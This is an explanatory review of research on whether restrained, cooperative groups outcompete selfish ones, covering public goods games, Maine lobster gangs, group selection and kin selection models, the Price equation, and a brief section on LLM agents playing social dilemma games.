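# Can restrained, cooperative groups outcompete selfish ones? Evidence from models, people, institutions and AI agents

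## Restraint, defection and what it means for a group to win

A social dilemma is a situation in which each member of a group gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. Members cooperate when they accept a loss or forgo a gain for the group's benefit, and defect when they don't. A free rider benefits from what others provide without contributing. During pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, for example, the city asked residents to cycle or walk. One car more or less made no difference to the air, so each resident did better by driving, and those who cycled breathed the drivers' exhaust.

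*Social Dilemmas* (1980), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, defines a social dilemma by two conditions. Each member earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect. Much selfish behaviour doesn't meet these conditions. Adam Smith's butcher, for example, feeds his customers by pursuing his own profit, so nobody needs to restrain him.

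Much of the research on social dilemmas is about how members of a single group can come to cooperate. Defectors do best inside a mixed group, but a group of cooperators usually does better than a group of defectors. When there are several groups, another question is which of these two advantages is larger, and under what conditions.

### A game for four players

The public goods game is a standard way to quantify this. Each player receives an endowment and either keeps it or contributes it to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who contributed nothing. For example, four players might each receive an endowment of 1, and the experimenter might double the pot.

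Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give the payoffs in a compact form. With *n* players, *c* contributors and a multiplier *k*:

- a contributor gets *kc/n*
- a free rider gets *kc/n* + 1

If all four contribute, the pot of 4 becomes 8 and each player gets 2. If nobody contributes, each keeps 1. If only three contribute, the pot of 3 becomes 6 and each player gets 1.5, but the free rider also keeps his 1 and ends with 2.5.

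| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |

So the free rider beats his companions, but the contributing group beats the selfish group by 8 to 4. Free riding is tempting because each contributed unit grows to 2 but returns only 0.5 to the person who gave it. The game is a social dilemma whenever the multiplier is larger than 1 and smaller than the number of players. If the multiplier is below 1, contributing reduces the group's total, and if it is above the number of players, contributors get back more than they give.

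The middle rows matter too, since real groups rarely consist only of contributors or only of free riders. With one free rider, the three contributors still get 1.5 each, more than anyone gets in the selfish group. With two free riders, the contributors get 1 each, no more than they would in the selfish group. A lone contributor gets 0.5, less than anyone in the selfish group.

### Earning more, and earning more than the neighbours

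The free rider in the second row gains 0.5 by not contributing, since he ends with 2.5 and would otherwise have had 2. His free riding also leaves each companion 0.5 worse off, so he finishes 1 ahead of them. Someone who cares only about his own payoff will look at the gain of 0.5, while someone who copies whoever is doing best in the group will look at the lead of 1.

These two measures can give opposite results. If the experimenter multiplies the pot by five, each contributed unit returns 1.25 to its giver, and when all four players contribute, each gets 5. If one player withholds, he gets 4.75, which is less than he would have got by contributing but more than the 3.75 each of the others gets.

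Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, reviews the biological version of this distinction. Cooperation is "weakly" altruistic if cooperators do worse than the defectors around them but better than they would have done by defecting, as in the fivefold game. Weak altruism can spread even when groups form at random, if competition between groups is strong enough. In the doubling game, cooperators do worse by both comparisons, which Smith calls "strong" altruism. Strong altruism can spread only with assortment, meaning that cooperators interact with each other more often than they would by chance. Some of the disagreement over whether selfless behaviour can evolve is about which of these two the word "altruism" covers.

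Groups can also beat their neighbours without earning more. In *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, Rebers and Koopmans (2012) used a game in which two groups of six students compete for a bonus of €43.20. Each student has €2 to keep or put into a group account, and the bonus is divided according to the difference between the two accounts. If everyone in one group contributes and nobody in the other does, the contributors take the whole bonus, €7.20 each, and their rivals have only the €2 they each kept. If both groups contribute in full, they split the bonus and each student ends with €3.60. If neither contributes, they also split it, but each student keeps the €2 and ends with €5.60. Contributions affect how the bonus is divided but not its size, so students end up poorer when both groups cooperate fully than when neither does.

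### Lobsters and ovens

"Restraint" covers two kinds of behaviour that may fare differently against rivals. One is restraint in using a common-pool resource, a stock such as a fishery that overuse depletes. It is hard to keep people away from such a stock, and whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. In an example from Dawes, a pasture can feed ten bulls to a weight of 1,000 pounds each, but an eleventh brings them all down to 900. A herdsman who had one bull and adds the eleventh now owns 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800, while the total on the pasture falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

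Harvest restraint means taking less from a shared stock so that it can regrow. Maine's lobster fishermen are a well-documented example. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* (Waring and Acheson, 2017) describes their "harbor gangs", groups of roughly eight to fifty boats that defend an unofficial territory. A fisherman who sets more traps catches more, so his neighbours set more as well, until everyone is doing extra work and untangling gear for fewer lobsters per trap. In the 1970s, four island gangs set their own trap limits. On one of the islands, Swan's Island, a limit of 475 traps cut costs and raised incomes. At least part of that gain came from cheaper fishing, so the gain alone does not prove that lobsters became more plentiful.

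Thrift means consuming less of one's own income and reinvesting the rest. Suppose two families each own a bakery that earns 100 a year. One family spends all of it, while the other lives on 80 and puts 20 towards a second oven. The first family lives better for a while, and the thrifty family pulls ahead only if the oven earns back more than it cost.

The difference is who can use what was not consumed. A lobster left on the seabed is available to the next boat, so harvest restraint can feed a group's rivals as well as the group. Swan's Island had this problem by 1984, when mainland boats were looking for more fishing grounds. The islanders persuaded the state to make their territory an official conservation zone, which shut the mainlanders out and limited traps inside it. An oven, by contrast, stays in the bakery, and the spendthrift neighbour cannot bake in it unless he buys it or takes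 it.

Thrift therefore needs secure property, whereas harvest restraint needs a boundary that outsiders respect. This seems to favor thrift, but thrift also has weaknesses. The family with the oven has to stay in business until the investment pays off, and in the meantime it has less to spend, which could matter if its rival is spending on a price war. If several families pool their savings in one fund, each may be tempted to withdraw more than its share, which recreates the commons problem within the group.

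### Five ways for a group to win

Group selection occurs when a trait spreads because groups with more of it grow faster, survive longer or find more imitators. Rebers and Koopmans list three routes for this from the literature: faster growth, being copied and direct contest. *Integrating evolutionary theory and social–ecological systems research to address the sustainability challenges* adds the movement of people towards more successful groups, and also counts survival, which is worth separating from growth. That makes five routes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

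A group can win by growing faster. If payoffs in the doubling game turned into children or new branches of a firm, the contributing group would have twice as much to grow with as the selfish one. But in a mixed group, the free riders would multiply faster than the contributors, so a full account has to add the change within groups to the change between them.

A restrained group can survive longer than a selfish one. If a bad season takes 1 from every player, members of the contributing group still have 1 left, while members of the selfish group have nothing. After a few such seasons, the restrained group might be the only one left, even if it has hardly grown.

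A successful group can attract members, because people move to where life is better. But newcomers may not bring the habits that made it better. A newcomer who free rides on three contributors earns 2.5, so the group is especially attractive to free riders.

Other groups may try to copy a restrained group's rules. In 2002 fishermen on Isle au Haut, having seen how the conservation zones around Swan's Island and Monhegan worked, asked the legislature for one of their own, but they did not get it. Researchers often model such copying as payoff-biased imitation, in which people are more likely to copy someone the more that person out-earns them. The effect depends on whom people compare themselves with. A contributor who earns 1.5 has a reason to defect if he compares himself with a free rider in his own group, who earns 2.5, but a reason to keep contributing if he compares himself with members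 of the selfish group, who earn 1.

A group can also displace its rivals by force. Around 1960, fishermen from upper Muscongus Bay began setting traps at the mouth of the bay, where fishermen from other harbours already fished. After years of cut trap lines, the invaders had turned the area into a shared fishing ground. Waring and Acheson attribute this to aggressive norms of expansion rather than careful harvesting. But raiding also takes cooperation, because a few people risk losing their gear, getting hurt and being prosecuted for territory that the whole gang can then use.

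The routes also work at different speeds. Smith cites an estimate that a cultural trait needs more than 500 years to spread through conflict between groups, and notes that migration and copying can be faster. People also don't always share the fate of their group, and can do well after its practices die out. Victors in war have often absorbed the defeated instead of killing them, and employees of a failed company can find work at another one.

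The evidence on the lobster gangs favours copying over growth or extinction. Waring and Acheson report that gangs seldom die out or multiply, and that successful practices have spread between them. But they reconstructed this from the historical record, and they found no direct evidence that gangs imitated each other's territorial tactics, though they think it likely.

### What rules add to good will

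Four well-meaning players can all contribute without any rules, but this becomes hard to sustain once one of them stops and the others see him finish ahead. A cooperative institution is an organisation or body of rules through which members restrain themselves and share the gains. Smith describes institutions as changing the "rules of the game", and with them the payoffs from cooperating and defecting.

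The most obvious tool is a sanction, a reward or punishment that members or officials impose for keeping or breaking a rule. Suppose the four players agree to fine free riders 0.6. Free riding among three contributors now yields 1.9, less than the 2 from contributing, so a player who compares the two payoffs will contribute. But the free rider still gets more than the three contributors, who get 1.5 each. If players learn by copying whoever gets the most in the group, a fine of 0.6 is too small. A fine of 1 would make their payoffs equal, and a larger fine would leave the free rider with less than the contributors.

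Sanctions depend on monitoring to detect cheats. On the Maine coast, a man who lands undersized lobsters can expect trouble from other fishermen as well as from state wardens. Membership rules decide who may share the gains. The harbor gangs more readily accept someone from a local family who began fishing as a teenager with a few traps, and they are rougher on a newcomer who has another income and starts with many. Shared reserves, which members fill in good years and draw on in bad ones, help a group survive a season that would ruin its members if each faced it alone.

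All of this takes resources. In the doubling game, the contributing group earns 4 more than the selfish group, so it ends up behind if it spends more than 4 on guards and meetings. Dawes describes a worker on a collective farm whose output helps pay for a policeman. The policeman, who could have been farming, is there to stop that worker from selling produce privately. Dawes warns that enforcement sometimes uses more resources than cooperation produces. Enforcement is itself a contribution, so members may prefer to leave it to someone else. Many communities that manage a common-pool resource address this by letting the person who catches a cheat keep the fine.

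Good institutions can arise without competition between groups. In the 1970s the Turkish fishing village of Alanya was exhausting its fish stocks, and after about a decade of trial and error the fishermen settled on a system of fishing rights that benefited everyone and exposed cheats quickly. Smith uses the case against theories in which cooperation spreads mainly because cooperative groups beat others, because Alanya had no rival to beat and copied nobody. A thriving restrained community shows that restraint can work, but it takes other evidence to show that restrained groups can outcompete selfish ones.

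### Language models as players

Some of the newest evidence comes from large language models (LLMs), programs that have learned from a very large body of text to produce text of their own. An LLM agent is an LLM that chooses actions in an environment, here usually a game. Willis and colleagues use "agent" as game theorists do, for anything that selects actions according to a strategy, whereas software companies tend to use it for a model with tools attached, such as a web browser. In their study, each model describes a strategy in plain words and then translates it into a short program, which plays the game without the model choosing each move.

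Willis and colleagues also describe how such agents could face a social dilemma outside the laboratory. In their example, many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to the same online service, which slows down for all of them if the total grows too large. Each assistant can take as much capacity as its user could want or hold back to keep the service available, but the assistants have no way of agreeing on a norm. Similarly, programs collecting training data for language models have already sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that the sites went offline.

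Agents of this kind become more or less common because people keep them, drop them or copy a setup that seems to work for someone else, not because the agents reproduce or starve. Willis and colleagues therefore simulated imitation, with users who compare payoffs in pairs and tend to switch to the model and instructions of whoever is earning more.

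## Models of selection between groups

The best-known claim that restrained groups outlast greedy ones comes from the Scottish zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards. In a 1962 book on how animals disperse, he argued that populations evolve to avoid overexploiting their food, and he interpreted a vast range of social behaviour as a way of keeping numbers down. As Sterelny explains the reasoning in *Return of the group*, populations without such mechanisms tend to erode their own resource base and go extinct, so groups that restrain their harvest outlast them.

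Wynne-Edwards knew that a less restrained animal could do well among restrained companions. According to Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 4*, he thought that selection between groups easily outweighed this advantage. The biologist David Sloan Wilson, a leading defender of group selection, helped found Prosocial World, so this history comes from one side of the dispute.

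Critics objected to the word "easily". The ornithologist David Lack argued that restraint in breeding can benefit the individual. A bird that lays seven eggs but can feed only four chicks may raise fewer than a bird that lays four, so small clutches are not evidence of sacrifice. George Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that group selection depends on assumptions that look very implausible when spelled out.

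Their main worry was that greed would spread within groups faster than extinction could remove greedy groups. Suppose one member of a restrained group of 100 is a mutant that takes more food and leaves 10% more offspring than the others. The ratio of greedy to restrained members then grows by 10% a generation, and the greedy make up half the group after about 48 generations. If groups typically last for hundreds of generations, greed will have spread through the restrained groups long before the greedy ones die out. A single greedy migrant has the same effect as the mutant, while a restrained migrant who joins a greedy group leaves fewer offspring than its neighbours. A wholly restrained group can therefore arise only by chance, which requires a small group, and it stays restrained only if hardly anyone moves in.

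Maynard Smith added the condition that a greedy group that has eaten all its food must not be able to move straight on to its restrained neighbours' food. This condition matters for any shared stock. At Swan's Island, the mainland boats threatened to do exactly this.

### Mice in haystacks

Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 8* describes a model that Maynard Smith sketched in 1964 of a mouse species that lives entirely in haystacks. A single fertilised female settles in each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice leave and mate across the whole population, and the cycle starts again in new haystacks. Aggressive mice do better than docile ones within a haystack, even though docile mice are better for the haystack as a whole.

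Maynard Smith assumed that if a haystack's founders carried even one aggressive gene, all the docile genes there would disappear before the mice dispersed. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 9* objects that this makes the docile gene as disadvantageous as possible. The objection is fair, because the model was meant to test whether selfishness spreads inside groups faster than groups can make up for it, and Maynard Smith assumed a large part of the answer.

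But looking only at the groups is no better. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* criticises microbiologists for still explaining cooperation as Wynne-Edwards did, by the greater fitness of cooperative groups, while neglecting what happens inside those groups.

### The Price equation

Around 1970 the population geneticist George Price found a way to separate the change between groups from the change within them. For groups of equal size, his equation is:

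*w̄* Δ*p̄* = Cov(*W*, *p*) + E(*W* Δ*p*)

*p* is the share of cooperators in a group, Δ*p* is the change in that share over a generation, and *W* is the average number of offspring per group member. Bars mark the same quantities for the whole population. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if groups with more cooperators tend to have more offspring, and E is the average over groups. The change in the overall share of cooperators is what they gain because cooperative groups grow faster, plus a negative term for what they lose because defectors outbreed them within each group, with both terms divided by the average number of offspring.

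Suppose two groups have 100 members each, with 80% cooperators in one and 20% in the other. A selfish member has 1 + 2*p* offspring, where *p* is the fraction of cooperators in its group, and a cooperator has 0.5 fewer. Offspring are the same type as their parent.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.1 | 0.9 | – |
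| Offspring per defector | 2.6 | 1.4 | – |
| Offspring of cooperators | 168 | 18 | 186 |
| Offspring of defectors | 52 | 112 | 164 |
| Cooperators after one generation | 76.4% | 13.8% | 53.1% |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises overall because group A, where most of the cooperators live, now has 220 members while group B has 130.

Members of group A have 2.2 offspring on average, members of group B have 1.3, and the overall average is 1.75. Group A is 0.45 above the overall average in offspring and 0.3 above it in its share of cooperators, and group B is below by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135. Dividing this by 1.75 gives a gain of 7.7 percentage points from selection between groups. Within groups, the share of cooperators fell by 3.6 points in A and 6.2 points in B. Multiplying each drop by the group's average number of offspring gives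 about 8 points in both cases, and dividing that by 1.75 gives a loss of 4.6 points. The gain minus the loss is 3.1 points, which is how much the overall share of cooperators rose.

The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any data. It can show how strong selection between groups was in a measured case, but not that such selection is strong in nature.

### Why the gain does not last

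Suppose the two groups go on breeding under the same rules, and nobody ever moves.

| Generation | Cooperators in group A | Cooperators overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 76.4% | 53.1% |
| 2 | 72.2% | 56.4% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 57.8% |
| 4 | 61.9% | 56.6% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 53.0% |
| 6 | 49.0% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 19.9% | 19.8% |

Cooperators' share of the total population rises for three generations, then falls below where it started. By the tenth generation, more than 99% of the population descends from group A. Faster growth by group A can then hardly raise the cooperators' overall share, which depends almost entirely on their decline within the group. Maynard Smith's haystack model in effect assumes that the mice stay together until the end of this process. If they left after three generations, the docile mice would have increased their share.

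For cooperation to keep spreading, members must leave their groups at the right time and form new groups that differ in their share of cooperators. If the 350 offspring of the first generation mix and then split at random into two large groups, both groups will have about 53% cooperators. Neither group then has an advantage, and a generation later the share of cooperators falls to 46.2%. Groups in the haystacks do differ, because each has so few founders that some get mostly docile genes by chance and others mostly aggressive ones.

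The outcome also depends on where the extra offspring go. If each group's land can feed only 100 animals, group A's 220 young and group B's 130 both fall to 100. Group A's higher productivity then gives it no advantage, and the overall share of cooperators falls to 45.1% in one generation. A restrained group that keeps its pasture in good condition can therefore beat its rivals through growth only if its surplus young can settle elsewhere.

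### Assortment

Cooperators increase their share of the population in this example only if the groups differ enough in composition. At the start, the average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators and the average defector in a group with 32%. This gap of 0.36 is a measure of assortment. Since each member gets 2 offspring times the group's share of cooperators, the gap gives the average cooperator 0.72 more offspring than the average defector, which exceeds the 0.5 that a cooperator gives up by cooperating. The cooperators' share would stay constant with a gap of 0.25, as in groups with 75% and 25% cooperators. With a smaller gap it would fall, however much better the cooperative group does.

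In groups that form at random, the gap is one divided by the size of the group, because a cooperator's group differs on average from a defector's only by the cooperator himself. The gap is 0.01 in a group of 100, far too small for cooperators to gain, but 0.33 in a group of three, which is large enough. A cooperator in a group of three, however, gets back 0.67 offspring from his own contribution, more than the 0.5 he gave up, so this is what Smith calls weak altruism. Strong altruism requires something that brings cooperators together, such as relatives staying near each other or people choosing their partners.

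### Groups that grow and split

Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, built a model in which groups themselves multiply, so that differences between them keep coming back. A population consists of *m* groups with at most *n* members each. A cooperator pays a cost *c* and provides a benefit *b*, which the other members of the group share. Then the following happens again and again:

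1. One individual in the whole population reproduces. Those with higher payoffs are more likely to be the one, and the offspring joins its parent's group.
2. If this takes the group past its maximum size, the group may split in two, with a small probability *q*. Its members fall into the two halves at random, and a randomly chosen group dies to make room.
3. If the group does not split, one of its members dies, again at random.

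Defectors have more offspring than cooperators in the same group. But groups of cooperators have higher payoffs, so they fill up sooner, split more often and replace other groups.

Traulsen and Nowak ask whether a single cooperator in a population of defectors is more likely to take over than a mutant with no effect. They assume that selection is weak, meaning that payoffs only slightly change the odds of reproducing. They also assume that groups split so rarely that either cooperators or defectors have taken over a group before it splits.

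The lone cooperator's descendants must first take over their own group. A mutant with no effect would manage this with a chance of 1 in *n*. Cooperating lowers the chance by a fraction roughly proportional to *cn*, because the cooperators carry their disadvantage through the whole climb from one member to *n*. After that, their group's descendants must replace the other groups. The chance of this without selection is 1 in *m*, and cooperation raises it by a fraction roughly proportional to (*b* − *c*)*m*. With many groups and many members, the gain is larger than the loss if (*b* − *c*)*m* is larger than *cn*, or in other words if

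*b/c* > 1 + *n/m*

Selection favours cooperation most readily when there are many small groups. With 200 groups, the benefit has to exceed 1.05 times the cost if each group has 10 members, and six times the cost if each has 1,000. In the doubling game for four players, a contributor loses 0.5 and brings the other three a total of 1.5, a ratio of 3. At that ratio, selection favours cooperation as long as the maximum group size is less than twice the number of groups.

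Here, selection "favours" a cooperator if it is more likely to take over than a mutant with no effect. In 200 groups of 10, such a mutant takes over about once in 2,000 tries, so a cooperator that does only a little better will still almost always die out.

Traulsen and Nowak also let offspring move to another group, with probability λ at each birth. The condition then becomes *b/c* > 1 + *n/m* + λ/*q*. The effect of migration depends on how often individuals move compared with how often full groups split.

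| Maximum size of the 200 groups | No migration | λ equal to *q* | λ ten times *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 2.05 | 11.05 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 7 | 16 |

Even with the smallest groups, the required ratio rises from 1.05 to 11.05 when migration is ten times as likely as a group splitting. This quantifies the objection about migrants that critics raised in the 1960s.

Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, derived a condition of the same form for organisms that all breed at once and then die. Their condition replaces λ/*q* with the number of migrants, which is twice the group size times the migration rate. This adds 2 to the required ratio for groups of 100 with 1% migration, and 100 for groups of 1,000 with 5% migration. Costly cooperation would therefore need very large benefits to spread in this way through genes in large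 human groups whose members often move or marry out. Smith also thinks that group selection on genes alone is unlikely to have played a major role in human evolution, because people migrate so much.

In both models, each group competes equally with every other group, near or far. But Akdeniz and van Veelen point out in *The cancellation effect at the group level* that if groups compete mainly with their neighbours, and neighbouring groups resemble each other, cooperative groups mostly face other cooperative groups, which are hard to beat. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes the result for costly cooperation as "harder, but not impossible".

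### Choosing among stable norms

In all these models, defectors do better than cooperators inside every mixed group. In 1990 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson instead studied norms that are stable once most people follow them, because anyone who deviates does worse. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both stable in this way. Suppose a group could have either of two stable norms, but one makes the group more likely to survive. Selection between groups can then favor that norm without having to offset a decline within the groups that follow it.

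In *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) simulate 50 groups of 1,000 people, each of whom follows either a helpful norm or another one. People who follow the helpful norm earn more than the rest of their group if over half of the group follows it, and less if under half does. For example, they earn 0.08 more when 90% follow it and 0.08 less when 10% do. People learn by payoff-biased imitation, which means they are more likely to copy someone who earns more. When the difference in earnings is 0.08, someone who meets a person with the other norm adopts it 54% of the time if that person earns more and 46% of the time if that person earns less. This small bias is enough to keep each group near the norm most of its members follow, even though 2% of the people whom members might copy come from other groups.

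In a model by Boyd and colleagues, one group starts out following a helpful norm and 49 do not. A group in which nobody follows the norm has a 1.5% chance of dying out each year, and a group in which everybody follows it never dies out. Boyd and colleagues chose the 1.5% figure to fit extinction rates in tribal societies. When a group dies out, people from a single surviving group resettle its land. In one run of 500 simulated years, the norm spread through the population. It brought its followers no extra income on average and spread only because their groups survived.

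The process is slow. At these extinction rates, the number of groups with the norm initially doubles about every fifty years. The slowness does no harm here, unlike in the two-group example, where a delay of six generations wiped out the cooperators' gain. The settlers need to come from one group. If they came from everywhere, a new group would start close to the population average, where few people follow the helpful norm, and would tip towards the other norm.

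Boyd and colleagues also measured how well groups stay different from one another. They started with 500 groups of 100, half following one norm and half the other, and let members copy outsiders 2% of the time. The share of all variation that lay between groups fell to about 0.2 when payoffs had only a weak influence on whom people copied, and settled at about 0.8 when the influence was strong. This share is the same quantity as the gap of 0.36 between the average cooperator's group and the average defector's. It shrinks as groups get larger if the influence is weak, but hardly changes with group size if the influence is strong. The mechanism can therefore work in groups far larger than is possible in models where altruists lower their own payoff.

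Strong imitation can also stop a helpful norm from spreading between groups. This happens if no groups die and people copy outsiders from anywhere. Outsiders may see that the norm's followers do well and copy them, but each early adopter is then surrounded by people with the other norm, does badly and gives it up. The helpful norm can still spread through extinction and resettlement. It can also spread without any group dying if people copy only members of a few neighbouring groups, because a successful group can then supply enough adopters to tip the group next to it, which tips the next. Boyd and Richerson model this second process in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* and present it as an explanation of why such norms are common.

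Some group still has to adopt the norm first, and selection between groups can't cause that. Boyd and colleagues suggest several kinds of accident that could. In one of their examples, the low-status men of a lakeside village, who could not become hunters or warriors, form a small fishing cooperative. The weather changes, fish becomes the main source of protein, and the fishermen gain prestige. Other villagers copy them for their skill and pick up their cooperative habits too.

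A stable norm is not necessarily good. Punishment and reputation can stabilise almost any norm, including ruthless spite, and so can conformity. A conformist learner who sees three out of four people behave in one way adopts that behaviour more than three quarters of the time. If this tendency is strong enough, it can preserve altruism even in a group where altruists earn less than others.

Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and colleagues disputed that culture helps in this way. They published models in which cultural transmission makes it harder for altruism to evolve, and one in which conformity does. Boyd and colleagues reply that these models assume either that imitation is very weak or that groups mix completely every generation, so groups cannot stay different for long. Both results can be correct under their own assumptions, so the disagreement is over which assumptions fit human societies.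 As evidence that groups can stay different, Boyd and colleagues cite neighbouring groups of a few thousand people who live a few kilometres apart but cannot understand each other's languages and have strikingly different moral systems.

This is good evidence that culture can maintain sharp boundaries. It is weaker evidence about restraint, because someone who speaks the wrong language is immediately worse off, while someone who takes too many fish gains unless others punish him. The 1990 mechanism applies to a harvest limit only where something like that punishment already exists.

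### Is it kin selection in other words?

While critics were attacking Wynne-Edwards, William Hamilton published a different explanation of altruism. An act that lowers the actor's fitness by *c* and raises a relative's by *b* can spread if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is their relatedness. Birch and Okasha (2015) trace the idea to a quip by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who reportedly said he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Maynard Smith recalls in an interview for Web of Stories that he, Lack and two colleagues agreed in Oxford that Hamilton was right and Wynne-Edwards was wrong, and coined the term "kin selection" to distinguish the two ideas.

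The distinction was less clear than they thought. In modern versions of Hamilton's rule, *r* measures how much better than chance an individual's type predicts the types of those it interacts with. In the two-group example, *r* is the gap of 0.36. The benefit, *b*, is 2 and the cost is 0.5, so *rb* is 0.72 and exceeds the cost by 0.22. Multiplying this difference by 0.25, the variance of a trait that half the population has, and dividing by 1.75 gives a rise of 3.1 percentage points, the same result as adding the changes between and within groups. *Price's equation made clear* derives both methods from Price's equation and concludes that a fierce debate of several decades was "largely over nothing".

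Traulsen and Nowak disagreed, presenting group selection as a process of its own and challenging kin selection theorists to derive their results. Lehmann and colleagues met part of that challenge by deriving the condition for selection to favor cooperation. Before one type has taken over a group, helping only lowers the helper's fitness. But splits and migration are so rare in the model that everyone in a group descends from one ancestor by the time groups compete. Relatedness within groups is then 1, its maximum, so helping a group-mate counts as much as helping oneself. Combining the two stages gives Traulsen and Nowak's condition.

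If the two approaches give the same results, the case for speaking of kin selection is mostly practical. West, Griffin and Gardner argue in *Social semantics* that its methods are more tractable and easier to apply to specific cases. In *Master Class*, an interview with David Sloan Wilson, the philosopher Jonathan Birch explains another of Gardner's arguments, that kin selection theory better handles populations in which some individuals matter more for reproduction than others, such as queens and workers in an insect colony. Lehmann and colleagues add that a second name for the same mechanism only causes confusion. Their analysis also shows that relatives who stay together and compete for the same places can lose all that they gained by helping each other, which talk of "good groups" can hide. This happened when groups A and B each had room for only 100 animals.

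Defenders of group selection answer that their way of dividing up the change shows a real conflict that is not visible in the single number *r*. In *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, Wilson and Wilson urged biologists to reconsider their rejection of group selection in the 1960s. Their guideline, as quoted in Scientific American's *Individual versus Group in Natural Selection*, is that adaptation at any level requires selection at that level and "tends to be undermined by natural selection at lower levels". This description is more useful for working out what an institution has to suppress and what it has to encourage. By 2017, David Sloan Wilson could write for Prosocial World that it had become almost mandatory for authors to acknowledge the equivalence of the two approaches. There was still open disagreement in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson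 attacked the theory behind kin selection in *Nature* and 137 biologists signed a reply accusing them of misunderstanding it.

The word "kin" fits culture particularly badly. In Boyd and colleagues' simulations with strong imitation, members of a group resemble each other because they have copied whatever succeeds there, and few of them got their norm from the same source. The weak-selection version of the kin selection condition also fails in this case, because a helpful norm can satisfy it and still not spread beyond the group where it began. As a kin selection theorist could point out, Hamilton's rule does hold if one measures costs, benefits and relatedness afresh in each generation, but it then describes each generation's change without predicting where the norm will end up. Predicting that requires following the groups separately, as Boyd and colleagues did.

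## Models of repeated dealing and punishment

In the models above in which cooperators give something up, defectors always gain ground inside a mixed group, and only competition between groups can offset this. That changes if members lose more than they gain by breaking a norm. People who will deal with each other again can stop cooperating with someone who lets them down, or punish him. If either threat works, a group can stay cooperative even without rivals.

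### When the game goes on

Suppose four players repeat the doubling game, and after each round the probability of another is δ. Everyone contributes until someone withholds, after which nobody contributes again. A player who withholds gets 2.5 instead of 2 in that round, but 1 instead of 2 in every later round. He gains 0.5 once and then loses 1 per round, so withholding benefits him only if the expected number of further rounds is below one half. That number is δ/(1 − δ), which is below one half when δ is less than one third.

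With *n* players and a multiplier *k*, withholding gains 1 − *k/n* once and loses *k* − 1 in each later round. Contributing is at least as good if

(*k* − 1) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − *k/n*

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (*n* − *k*)/(*k*(*n* − 1))

| Multiplier | Chance needed with 4 players | Chance needed with 64 players |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

Group size seems to matter little. In the doubling game, the chance of another round needed to sustain cooperation stays below 0.5 however many people play. But the formula assumes that nobody makes mistakes and that everyone sees every defection, and both assumptions become less realistic as groups grow.

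Suppose each player accidentally fails to contribute 1% of the time. Cooperation then ends at the first accident, which four players can expect around round 25 and 64 players around round 2. The players could be more forgiving and stop contributing for only one round after a defection. A defector then loses 1 only once, so the required chance of another round rises to 0.5 for four players and 0.97 for 64. Poor monitoring also raises the required chance. If the players notice only one defection in ten, the original rule works only when the chance of another round is at least 0.83 for four players and 0.91 for 64.

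The formula also doesn't show whether cooperation will arise. If nobody expects the others to contribute, keeping the endowment is the best choice however long the game lasts. Unfair arrangements can be stable too. Suppose three players contribute in every round, the fourth never does, and the three agree to stop for good if one of them withholds. Each contributor gets 1.5 per round, compared with 1 if everyone stopped, so the arrangement can last if the chance of another round is at least 0.5. The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that if a game is likely enough to continue, almost any division of the gains can last as long as everyone gets more than under general defection. Selection between groups, as proposed by Boyd and Richerson, is one possible explanation of how populations end up with the better outcomes.

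### Who does the punishing?

If a group of 64 stops all contributions to discipline one free rider, the 63 loyal members lose their gains too. Punishing only the free rider avoids this, but someone has to do it. Suppose one of three contributors in the doubling game pays 0.3 to fine the free rider 0.6, and the free rider contributes from then on. The punisher's income rises from 1.5 to 2 a round, so he recovers his 0.3 in the next round. The other two contributors get the same increase without paying for the fine.

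Second-order free riders contribute but leave the punishing to others. Punishing here is what Smith calls weak altruism, because it benefits the punisher but benefits the other contributors more. If members copy whoever earns most, they will therefore stop punishing, and free riding can then return.

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) argues that individual advantage can be enough to sustain punishment. It builds on a 1992 model by Boyd and Richerson, in which punishers, contributors who don't punish and free riders can all coexist if punishers gain enough from punishing to make up for what they lose by it. In that model, punishers punish every free rider every time, which is wasteful when a group has several punishers. The 2015 model instead lets the probability of punishing evolve.

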